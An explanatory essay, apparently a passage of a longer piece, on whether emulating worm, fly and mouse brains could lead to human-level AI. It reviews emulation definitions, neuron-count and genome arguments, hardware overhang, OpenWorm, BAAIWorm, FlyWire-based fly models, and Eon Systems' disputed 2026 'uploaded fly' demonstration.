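# Emulating insect and mouse brains as a route to human-level AI, and the part played by hardware

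## What is the proposal, and what does it assume?

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy a nervous system into software closely enough that the program behaves like the original, and for the same internal reasons. It is one proposed route to human-level AI, meaning a system that can do the intellectual work of a capable person. Researchers would start with a small animal such as a worm or an insect, then move on to a mouse and finally a human. They might stop at the mouse if they had learned enough by then to build human-level AI without copying a person. A related claim is that computers will be more than powerful enough by the time the software is ready, so human-level systems could run in large numbers from the start.

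Brains work mainly through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A typical neuron collects signals on its dendrites, a tree of branching fibres. If enough signals arrive close together, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at tiny junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that pushes the next cell towards or away from firing. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use, and learning and memory depend on these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Most neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, however, probably never spike and instead pass on smoothly graded signals. In all these animals, slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, also alter the way many neurons at once respond to their inputs.

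### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs and starting conditions, regardless of how it works internally. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a large language model trained on one person's diary can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it would probably make up a plausible answer, because a diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

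Much richer records have the same problem. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap from which the 2025 report takes its two definitions, considers a recording of a person's experiences and actions over a lifetime. It estimates that the recording would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths. That is at most about two bits per synapse, without counting the information needed to specify which two neurons each synapse joins.

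They also defined the distinction mathematically. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t, receives an input I, and changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X(t), rule F and output function G. The second *simulates* the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if it does this and F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The diary model produces similar outputs, but its F is a different rule.

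Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for a brain. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that the smallest difference at the start grows until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the living brain. An emulation that met this standard would do what the original might have done.

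Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of detail. At the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap, John Fiala listed eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions between molecules. Participants' opinions in an informal poll centred on levels four to six. Level four covers networks of spiking neurons, level five adds the voltages and ion channels in separate parts of each cell, and level six adds the concentrations of chemicals inside those parts. In 2025 Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, set his lower bar for a "biologically faithful" emulation at a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, detailed neurons of several compartments, full growth and pruning of connections, diverse cell types including some that are not neurons, interacting neuromodulators, millisecond timing and a virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues define a similar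 baseline, but they count a model that meets it only as a candidate emulation, because only comparison with the living animal can show whether the model is accurate.

### What an emulation needs

An emulation draws on a wiring map, on recordings of activity, and on a computer model fitted to both.

The wiring map, called the connectome, shows which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers make it from dead tissue. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map shows the network's architecture but much less about how its parts behave, because electron microscopy reveals little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which ion channels sit in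 a cell's membrane. These help determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

Recordings from the living animal fill some of that gap. Researchers use the recorded firing rates and timing to set the model parameters that the wiring doesn't determine. They can also hold some recordings back and test whether the finished model predicts them. Passive recording often can't identify a single correct set of parameters, so experimenters also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and observe how the rest of the network responds.

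Modellers then use the map and measurements to build a computer simulation, with equations for each neuron and synapse. They can connect it to a simulated or robotic body, so that sensory input drives the network and its motor output produces behaviour to compare with the animal's. Where the two differ, the data or the equations are incomplete or wrong, and the mismatch gives researchers some idea of what to measure next.

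Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work differently in 2008. Their three capabilities were scanning the brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model. They did not list recording from the living brain as a separate capability. Instead, their roadmap included a milestone at which researchers would demonstrate that they could deduce all the relevant functional properties from the scan, and it listed how much of this was possible among its main uncertainties. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, inferring function directly from structure remains unsolved. This matters more for larger brains, because most of their neurons are out of reach of live recording. Researchers can image fixed tissue over years, but they can record neurons only while the animal is alive and the neurons are active.

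### The ladder of sizes

Schons gives neuron counts for the animals that the proposal would climb through. The ratios in the last column follow from them.

| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the animal above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | – |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 460 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 |

The human brain has roughly 285 million times as many neurons as the worm. The multiple from fly to mouse is only slightly larger than the multiple from worm to fly, which is part of why the sequence looks achievable, but the multiple from mouse to human is more than twice as large as either. Neuron counts also understate the difficulty, because mammalian neurons are bigger and more intricate than a fly's and each one takes more work to emulate. The counts measure how much there is to copy rather than how intelligent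 an animal is. An elephant, for example, has an estimated 257 billion neurons, about three times the human figure.

### Where the proposal came from

Sandberg and Bostrom credit the first careful analysis of brain emulation to a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle on mapping the human brain's connections with electron microscopes and image-analysis software. The argument about hardware comes from robotics. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared the human retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job, scaled up the computing power required to the whole brain, and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. He had in mind efficient programs that would match what assemblies of a thousand neurons accomplish, rather than a copy of the brain that simulates the neurons. He argued more broadly that progress in AI follows the computing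 power available to AI researchers, which by his reckoning had been stuck at about insect level from 1960 to 1990.

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in comments published with the essay, that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they thought progress was limited by the knowledge in their programs. If they were right, faster machines gave no particular reason to expect progress on those problems. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both great computing power and a large store of knowledge. He proposed to build this foundation from the bottom up, with robots that would retrace the evolution of the brain in several stages. This was already a stepwise route, but it relied on engineering and did not involve scanning animals.

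Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure as the low end of a range. He thought machines could get the software by imitating the brain's basic principles. To learn as a child does, they would need the brain's learning rules, something like the initial architecture of a newborn's cortex, and a rich stream of sensory input. He suspected there might be only two or three learning rules, and guessed that neuroscience might supply the missing knowledge in about fifteen years. He said this would not require a biologically realistic model of the brain. In a 2005 postscript, he described uploading, the mapping and emulation of a particular human brain, as "an extreme version of the bottom-up method".

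The 2008 roadmap covered that extreme version and set out the order in which animals would be emulated. In the first phase, researchers would develop scanning, interpretation and modelling on small pieces of tissue, and find out what level of detail an emulation requires. The second phase would begin once they had an automated pipeline that turned a tissue sample into a running model. The main task would then be scaling up, starting with a worm or another animal with a fixed number of cells, followed by a more complex invertebrate such as a snail or an insect, then a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and a human. For the invertebrate stage, the roadmap proposed a rather good test, in which researchers would train the animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation still showed the trained response.

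Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished degrees of success. A *species-generic* emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species. An *individual* emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the particular brain that was scanned. A species-generic human emulation would be enough for human-level AI, though it would presumably need to be educated first. Anyone hoping to survive as an upload would need at least an individual emulation.

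### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Researchers can emulate the brain of a small animal, such as a worm or a fruit fly.
2. The same method, scaled up, works for a mouse.
3. The method then works for a human brain, or else the animal emulations teach researchers enough to build human-level AI without a human emulation.
4. By that time computing hardware will be ample, enough for many human-level systems and not just for one.

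If all four hold, human-level AI arrives by way of brain emulation, and it arrives in quantity.

Premises 1 to 3 are about biology and how well microscopes, recordings and models can capture it. They rest on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that there is some level of detail below which finer events don't matter to what the brain does, much as one can follow a computer's logic without following the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such level. If brains have none either, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible, and the argument gets no further than the worm. A cruder objection, which Schons reports from critics, is that scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still have no convincing digital worm.

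Premise 3 looks safer than the others because it can be true in two ways, but the two make quite different demands. Emulation is attractive largely because it is supposed to work without an understanding of the whole brain. If researchers know the parts and the local rules by which they interact, the emulation should reproduce the brain's behaviour even if nobody can explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that in practice some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data are relevant. But to build human-level AI from the lessons of a mouse, researchers would need the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. A perfect mouse emulation that nobody could explain would satisfy premise 2 without supporting this version of premise 3.

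The hardware premise makes two claims. The weaker is that there will be enough computing power to run one human-level system, and the stronger is that there will be far more than enough. The stronger claim describes a *hardware overhang*, in which the computers already built when the software for human-level AI appears far exceed what one copy needs. The 2008 roadmap describes this idea but doesn't use the term. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that if scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron models mature last, the computers will already exist, and even small projects could move quickly from simple organisms to complex ones.

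The neuroscience and the computing can fail independently. Neuroscientists might emulate every brain on the ladder, but find that a single human emulation takes up the world's largest computer and runs slower than a living brain. Human-level AI would then exist with no hardware overhang. Alternatively, computers might become far more powerful than any brain emulation requires while researchers still cannot emulate the worm. Those computers could run human-level AI of some other design, but the emulation route would have contributed nothing to it.

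One unknown, the level of detail a model needs, still affects both sides. Computing demands rise steeply as a model goes from whole neurons down to compartments, chemicals and single molecules. If the biology requires a lower level than the workshop participants supposed, emulation might still be possible in principle, but hardware that looked ample for simple neurons could fall far short.

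## Why start with insects and mice, and would the lessons carry over to people?

Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation can leave out. The best reason to start with small animals is that researchers may soon be able to test this in them, which they can't do in a mouse or a human. In a larval zebrafish, microscopes can already record the activity of about 80% of the brain's neurons while the fish is alive, and researchers can map the same brain's wiring afterwards. A mouse's brain is too thick for this because its tissue scatters light. Microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and the largest recordings cover about a million of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

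Zanichelli and colleagues base their "detail-first" strategy on this difference. Researchers would record neural activity, map the wiring and identify the molecules in cells and synapses, all in the same individual worms, zebrafish and fruit flies. They could then learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry relate to its activity, and check each prediction against the recordings. In larger brains, where most neurons cannot be recorded, they would have to rely on that relation without being able to check it everywhere.

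The data should come from the same individuals because even worms, whose nervous systems are unusually uniform, differ from one another. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodite worms of the same age. A model that combined one worm's wiring with another's activity might fail only because the animals differed. Matched datasets are still very rare. In one of the few attempts, a team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish for about two hours, and in 2025 it was still reconstructing that fish's wiring.

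With matched data, modellers could also find out which details matter by removing them. They would build the fullest model the data allow, confirm that it behaves like the living animal, then delete one feature, such as the gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), and see what errors result. Zanichelli and colleagues review tests of this kind on a model of the fly's visual system, which showed that performance depended heavily on marking each synapse correctly as exciting or inhibiting the next cell.

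The procedure can mislead. Two features may do the same job, so removing either one changes nothing but removing both makes the model fail. More than one set of parameters often fits the same recordings, so a model retuned after each deletion may match them for the wrong reasons. Experimenters can guard against this by silencing neurons in the living animal and checking whether the model predicts the result without further tuning.

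### Insects as an intermediate goal

Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, argued for starting with insects partly to build confidence in brain emulation. He said there was too little data and computing power to emulate a human brain, but a "virtual insect" could be ready within 20 years. He argued that until one existed, funders would still see human brain emulation as too radical to support, and that a working insect emulation would win over scientists, businesspeople and policymakers. Such support matters since the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

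This is a guess about how funders would react, and later versions of the argument give the decisive role to the mouse. In *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, a survey for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, Collins suggests that a mouse emulation might convince the scientific community that the goal is worth pursuing. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect a mouse emulation to set off massive investment in human-scale work. They want emulations of smaller animals to justify the mouse programme first, since it would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

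Collins also thought insects worth emulating for their own sake. Honeybees can count, remember things for months, and tell one another where food is by dancing. He hoped engineers could use circuits from insect brains in robots and AI without fully understanding them. He conceded that this depends on how separable the parts of an insect brain are, and he cited evidence of much crosstalk between them.

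He said integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, were "almost certainly" too simple. Each neuron should have many compartments, each with its own electrical state, and the model should include synaptic change, chemical signalling and the influence of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He thought modellers could leave out the movements of individual molecules and model the body in less detail. An earlier virtual worm with springs for muscles still moved like a worm. Hormones would be harder to model, because their effects depend so much on context.

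Collins still held this view after other researchers used integrate-and-fire neurons to predict some of a fly's feeding and grooming responses. He argued that success with two circuits didn't show that such simple neurons would be enough for a whole brain. He may be right, but the detail-first strategy is meant to settle such questions by experiment.

### What each animal would settle

Researchers can use the worm to test how much detail an emulation needs. It is probably the only animal they could model at very high resolution today, and an ordinary computer can run such a model. Zanichelli and colleagues want to use one to learn how much gap junctions and signals outside the synapses contribute, and whether neurons of the same type can share the same settings. An experiment has already given reason not to rely on wiring alone. When experimenters stimulated neurons in the worm's head with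 light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring map predicted, because some neurons were also influencing others through chemicals released outside synapses. But worms rely on such signals unusually heavily, and many of their neurons don't spike, so other animals may need a different level of detail.

A fly emulation would face harder tests. Using automated analysis of posture, researchers have distinguished more than 100 behavioural states in flies, which also court, fight and learn. Geneticists can switch a single type of fly neuron on or off, often more precisely than in any other animal, so a fly model's predictions are comparatively easy to check. The drawback is that insects are only distantly related to mammals, and their brains are organised very differently.

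The larval zebrafish would reduce that distance. It has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly, but its brain is a vertebrate one with layered structures. However, at five to seven days old, the usual age for these experiments, the fish is growing so fast that its brain can change substantially within hours. It also has little memory or individual character at that age.

Collins adds several more steps. One is *Megaphragma*, a wasp a fifth of a millimetre long with about 8,600 brain cells, which would fit between the worm and the fly. Another is the Etruscan shrew, a mammal whose brain has about a sixth the volume of a mouse's. Its cortex is at most about half a millimetre thick, thin enough for microscopes to record through its full depth. Between the mouse and the human he favours the marmoset, a small, very vocal monkey with a brain of about 8 cubic centimetres. He doesn't expect researchers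 to take the steps in strict order.

Emulating a mouse would test whether the method works on a mammal's cortex at all, whereas the question with insects is how much detail to include. Modellers would have to infer what most of the mouse's neurons do. A research consortium called MICrONS recorded tens of thousands of neurons in one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, then mapped the same tissue with electron microscopes. Researchers can use these data to work out how structure relates to activity before they try to apply that relation to the rest of the brain.

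If the method worked on a mouse, extending it to people would be largely a matter of scale, since the human brain has about 3,000 times the volume. It would also depend even more on inference, because researchers can record from single neurons in people only in clinical settings and in tiny patches of tissue. Mice are also not "miniature humans", as Zanichelli and colleagues put it. People rely on vision far more than mice do, and a person with a mouse's eyesight would be considered legally blind.

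### Innate and learned wiring

The most serious doubt about this sequence is whether a fly's brain and a mammal's get their abilities in the same way. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) observes that wiring is similar from fly to fly and drives what the fly's brain does, whereas learning drives much of what mammalian cortex does. One of his examples is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons connected so that activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, keeping track of the rotation. The wiring diagram more or less shows how the compass works.

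In 1998, Moravec gave a reason to expect such a difference. An insect's genome holds a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand or so neurons. A human genome holds a few billion bits, too few to do the same for around a hundred billion neurons.

The table shows roughly how large the gap is by giving the number of partners each genome could specify per neuron if it encoded nothing else. Picking out one neuron among N takes log₂ N bits. The calculation assumes 300 million bits for the fly genome and 3 billion each for the mouse and human genomes, which are similar in size.

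| Animal | Genome bits per neuron | Bits to specify one partner | Partners per neuron the genome has room for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 2,100 | 17 | about 125 |
| Mouse | about 43 | 26 | fewer than 2 |
| Human | about 0.03 | 36 | about 0.001 |

Only about 0.01% of the neuron pairs in a fly's brain share a synapse, or roughly 14 partners per neuron. A complete list of these connections would take up about a tenth of the fly's genome. The mouse and human genomes could not come close to holding such a list, because many mouse and human neurons have thousands of synapses. In this respect, the mouse is much closer to humans than to the fly.

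The calculation doesn't prove that mammals learn the rest of their wiring, because a genome can contain instructions for growing one small circuit many times over. The fly's visual system, for example, consists of hundreds of similar columns. The human genome is too small to hold a neuron-by-neuron blueprint of the brain, but we can't tell from its size how much of the wiring comes from repeated patterns or chance and how much from experience. Moravec himself pictured the human brain as largely regular structures, from which learning trims neurons away.

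Insect behavior isn't wholly hardwired, so insects differ from mammals only in degree. Male flies remember being rejected by a mate, and genetically identical flies keep individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right, for days.

A scan of an adult mouse's brain copies the wiring whether genes or experience put it there, so making the scan doesn't require knowing how the mouse learned. But learned wiring still makes the work after the scan harder.

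Data from different individuals is harder to pool in mammals than in flies. If all flies are wired much alike, a researcher can measure a type of neuron in one fly and use the result in a model of another. In a mammal's cortex, averaging over individuals would blur whatever each had learned. Collins criticised the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, for filling its virtual cortex with connections typical of each layer, and doubted that this approach would accurately reproduce even an insect's behaviour.

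The strength of each synapse becomes more important too. Wiring maps don't record it directly, so the fly models that Mineault describes use the number of synapses between two neurons as a rough substitute. That count would be a poor guide wherever learning had changed the strength of synapses but not their number. Collins suggests estimating strength from the size of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, because the two are strongly correlated. If those estimates proved accurate enough, a scan could recover a good part of what the animal had learned.

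Researchers could also draw the wrong lesson from a small animal. If a fly emulation with fixed synapses reproduced feeding and grooming perfectly, someone might conclude that plasticity was unnecessary, even though the tests didn't involve learning. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a test in which researchers train an animal before scanning it. This would be more informative than testing any number of innate behaviours, and continuing to train the emulation afterwards would be better still. Bees might be good subjects because they have only about a million neurons and, according to Collins, bumblebees can learn to solve a puzzle by watching another bee that already knows how.

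### Which lessons carry over

Defenders of the stepwise route can reply that fly and human brains are built from much the same parts. Both have spiking neurons and chemical synapses, and researchers can map their wiring by much the same methods. This reply is most convincing for the mapping tools. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, and much of that saving came from faster microscopes and better tracing software, which are useful for any brain. These tools carry over imperfectly, however, because proofreading, the correction of the software's tracing errors, remains a bottleneck for the large, intricate neurons of mammals.

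Researchers can also develop the tools directly in mice. MICrONS began work on mouse cortex in 2016, two years before another team published images of a complete adult fly brain. The research organisation E11 Bio used mouse tissue to develop a method for labelling neurons with protein "barcodes", which lets software match up broken pieces of the same cell. It makes sense to attempt whole brains in steps, from insects to mice and then people, but researchers have developed tools for later steps before finishing earlier ones.

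Methods for validating emulations should carry over fairly well. The field has no agreed standard for judging an emulation yet, and developing one would be cheapest in a small animal. Researchers can practise testing models against that animal's recordings and behaviour, then do the same with a mouse. With the mouse, they would have fewer recorded neurons to compare, and for learned behaviour they would need to know that mouse's history.

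The general form of a neuron model carries over between species better than the numbers do. The same kinds of equations describe ion channels in a worm and a mouse, but with different values. One worm model lacked measurements for most of the animal's ion channels and used values from related channels in other species, which Collins describes as prone to error. Researchers have characterised the electrical behaviour of mouse cortical neurons relatively well, but comparable measurements are hard to make in flies.

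Findings about which details matter need more caution. If a fly emulation fails without a certain feature, modellers have good reason to look for that feature's role in a mouse, but if it works without the feature, they can't assume that a mouse emulation will too.

Lessons about learned wiring and plasticity are the hardest to carry over from insects to people. Flies and bees may well reveal something general about how synapses change, but they have no cortex, and most of what a human-level system would need to know is learned. The mouse is a much better guide because its cortex has layers and areas with well-studied human counterparts, and mouse and human brains resemble each other far more than either resembles a fly's. A working fly emulation would show that a small brain can be emulated, but whether the same method works on a mouse would still have to be tested mostly in mice.

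## Has anyone emulated a worm or a fly?

Nobody has emulated a worm or a fly yet. Several teams have built models that reproduce part of what a worm's or fly's nervous system does, and in March 2026 a company claimed to have "uploaded" a fly. All of these models leave out most of what the animal can do. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues scored the published brain models of several species on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all ten.

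### The worm

White and colleagues published the worm's first wiring map in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the work, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. It combines data from five worms, including a larva and a male, so it matches no single animal exactly. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms, and the wiring is now one of the best-known things about the animal.

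OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, set out to turn this wiring into a whole virtual animal. Its software can treat the neurons as simple integrate-and-fire units or give them several compartments and realistic ion channels, and it links them to a simulated body. The virtual worm can crawl, but in the version the project described in 2018, signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the worm touched or smelled could affect its movements. Unlike real worms, it also couldn't steer by chemicals or temperature, or learn.

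BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates the feedback between a worm's brain, body and surroundings. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real cells, and set the values for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from living worms. The network controls a simulated body with 96 muscles, which moves along a chemical gradient in a realistic zigzag.

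The modelled brain does produce this movement. When the team deleted the synapses and gap junctions, or the neurons' branches, activity in the network broke down and the worm had trouble moving forward. But the team's fitting procedure set the properties of the synapses without strictly matching them to the chemicals that the real neurons release, so the network could be a simulation and not an emulation. It also reproduces only one kind of behaviour, and the team's tests didn't cover learning.

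Better recordings would show which model is right, but they are hard to get. Nobody has recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once, and the best recordings cover about half. In one of the largest studies, Atanas and colleagues followed about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. They used calcium imaging, in which a protein glows when a neuron is active, and took fewer than two images a second. A crawling worm bends, so its neurons keep shifting under the microscope. Electrodes record much faster, but experimenters have to hold the worm still and cut through its outer layer, and they can reach only one or a few cells at a time.

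### "302 neurons and still no worm"

Critics take the worm's history as a reason to expect little success with a fly, let alone a mouse.

Defenders reply that the worm projects lacked data beyond the wiring map, and that emulating a worm is still possible in principle. Researchers couldn't switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and the tools for recording many neurons at once came later. Even now, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes neuropeptides, the small signalling proteins that many neurons release. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, and researchers have already matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

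Organisation is also a problem. Many laboratories study the worm, but none has all the skills an emulation needs, and their data are scattered and in different formats. In 2021, Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called for a dedicated institute. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

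Simeon and colleagues (2024) give some idea of how much data might be needed. They trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its earlier activity, using recordings from 284 worms. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. With the type of network that improved most with extra data, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, accurate predictions over about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks didn't use the wiring map, so a model that did might need much less data.

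The missing data explain the history of worm emulation well enough. The explanation implies that a good emulation should follow once the data are collected, but nobody has tested that yet. It also gives little reason for optimism about mice, since most of their neurons can't be recorded live.

### How to turn a wiring map into a fly model

The fly became a serious candidate for emulation in 2024, when the FlyWire project published the first complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain. The brain came from a female and contains more than 50 million synapses. People spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing errors, or about 19 minutes per neuron. When another team first traced cells in the same kind of images in 2018, each neuron took more than 11 hours.

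In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) made a working model from this map using a five-step method and very few assumptions.

1. For each pair of neurons, take the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i from the map. Call this number Aᵢⱼ.
2. Give each number a sign. Software predicts from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether the neuron excites its partners (plus) or inhibits them (minus).
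3. Treat every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with the same resting voltage, firing threshold, time constant and synaptic delay.
4. Set the strength of each connection to w × Aᵢⱼ, where w is a single constant for the whole brain.
5. Make some sensory neurons fire, and see which other neurons fire as a result.

In its usual form, the equation for the voltage V of neuron i is

τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + gᵢ(t)

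Here V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to it, and gᵢ is the input from other neurons. Each spike in neuron j changes gᵢ by w × Aᵢⱼ after a short delay, and the effect then fades. When the voltage reaches the threshold, neuron i fires and its voltage resets. The only number the team fitted was w, which they found by trial and error.

When the team activated the model's sugar- or water-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Stimulating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activated the circuit flies use to groom their antennae. Nobody had programmed feeding or grooming into the model, so the wiring and the signs must carry much of the information about these responses. Both responses are innate, though, and follow fairly direct paths from the senses to the muscles. The model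 doesn't represent hunger, mood or memory, so it responds to sugar the same way whether it is simulating a starving fly or one that has just eaten.

Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, has since claimed that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", in a launch text that Human Progress reprinted under the title *The first multi behavior brain upload*. The model had no body, so the team could only check whether stimulating some neurons made the right other neurons fire, including the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The figure therefore can't measure how well a virtual fly moves. Such a score also depends on how many of the tested neurons have no effect. If only 10 of 100 types of neuron made a fly extend its proboscis, a model that always predicted no response would be right 90% of the time.

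*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) models this system in another way. Because the system's columns are so alike, the team could take detailed maps of a small region and repeat the pattern across 721 columns. The model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. Data on gene activity helped determine which connections excite and which inhibit.

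The team left open each neuron type's time constant and resting voltage, and the strength of each kind of connection, which multiplied the number of synapses. They found these values by training the network to detect motion. They turned frames from *Sintel*, an animated film, into signals from a fly's eye, and adjusted the values until a small decoding network could calculate the direction and speed of motion in each part of the scene from the neurons' activity. They then compared the model with published recordings from real flies, which they hadn't used in training, and found that it predicted neurons' activity across the motion-detecting system.

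Unlike the feeding model, this result shows that researchers can infer some of what a wiring map leaves out without measuring it. But they need to know what the circuit is for. Biologists had good reason to think these neurons detect motion, whereas for most of the brain, nobody could name a single task to train a model on. The visual model is also a template drawn from many copies of the same circuit, so it doesn't show how experience has changed any particular fly's visual system.

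### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself, and eating. Eon's founder and chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The company soon published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

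Eon had joined together three existing pieces of work: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and a virtual body called NeuroMechFly. The body has 87 joints and comes from a group at EPFL, a Swiss university. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes how its second version gained virtual eyes and antennae. Eon ran the brain and body in a loop of four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or "dust" gathering on the antennae. The program activates the matching sensory neurons.
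2. The brain model works out how activity spreads from those neurons.
3. The program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and turns it into simple commands, such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Most of the chosen neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the virtual fly, and another, oDN1, sets its forward speed. A motor neuron called MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. Eon also chose by hand how much a given firing rate turns the fly or speeds it up.

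Eon used slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly, rather than the brain model, to work out how to move the legs. Their developers had already trained them to walk by imitating real flies. In a real fly, the nerve cord does much of this work, but FlyWire mapped only the brain. Eon compares the model's descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which one can predict much of what the car will do without modelling its engine. It also admits that the activity in the visual system is "somewhat decorative", because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

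The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body like this can hide a bad brain model. The controllers turn even noisy or badly timed signals into neat steps, so a random signal, or another animal's brain, could also produce fly-like movement. The virtual world may also be so simple that the fly never has to choose between sensible actions. Fly-like movement doesn't require a fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

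Some of the criticism came from Eon's own advisers. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had told the company not to claim that it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. He accused Eon of trying to steal the credit from whoever eventually uploads one.

Eon has conceded much of this. In its account, the company says the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour, and it lists learning, hormones and internal states among the missing parts. Andregg said the team couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned that fly's body, and that the company plans to scan a brain and body together. Shiu told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, 2026) that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied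 model.

It seems fair to call Eon's fly an "embodied model" but not to call it "uploaded". The brain model determines whether the fly turns, grooms or feeds, but Shiu's team had already found its grooming and feeding responses in 2024, without a body. The new part is the connection between brain and body, much of which Eon designed itself. *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that when the demonstration came out, Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for this connection. Other researchers therefore couldn't simply swap in a scrambled brain model to see whether the fly behaved differently.

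### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk proves little about the brain model controlling it. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they got a virtual fly to walk by connecting its body to a model of the worm's 302 neurons. Signals from the body went into the worm's network, and an artificial network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The team trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of a real fly, and left the worm's wiring unchanged.

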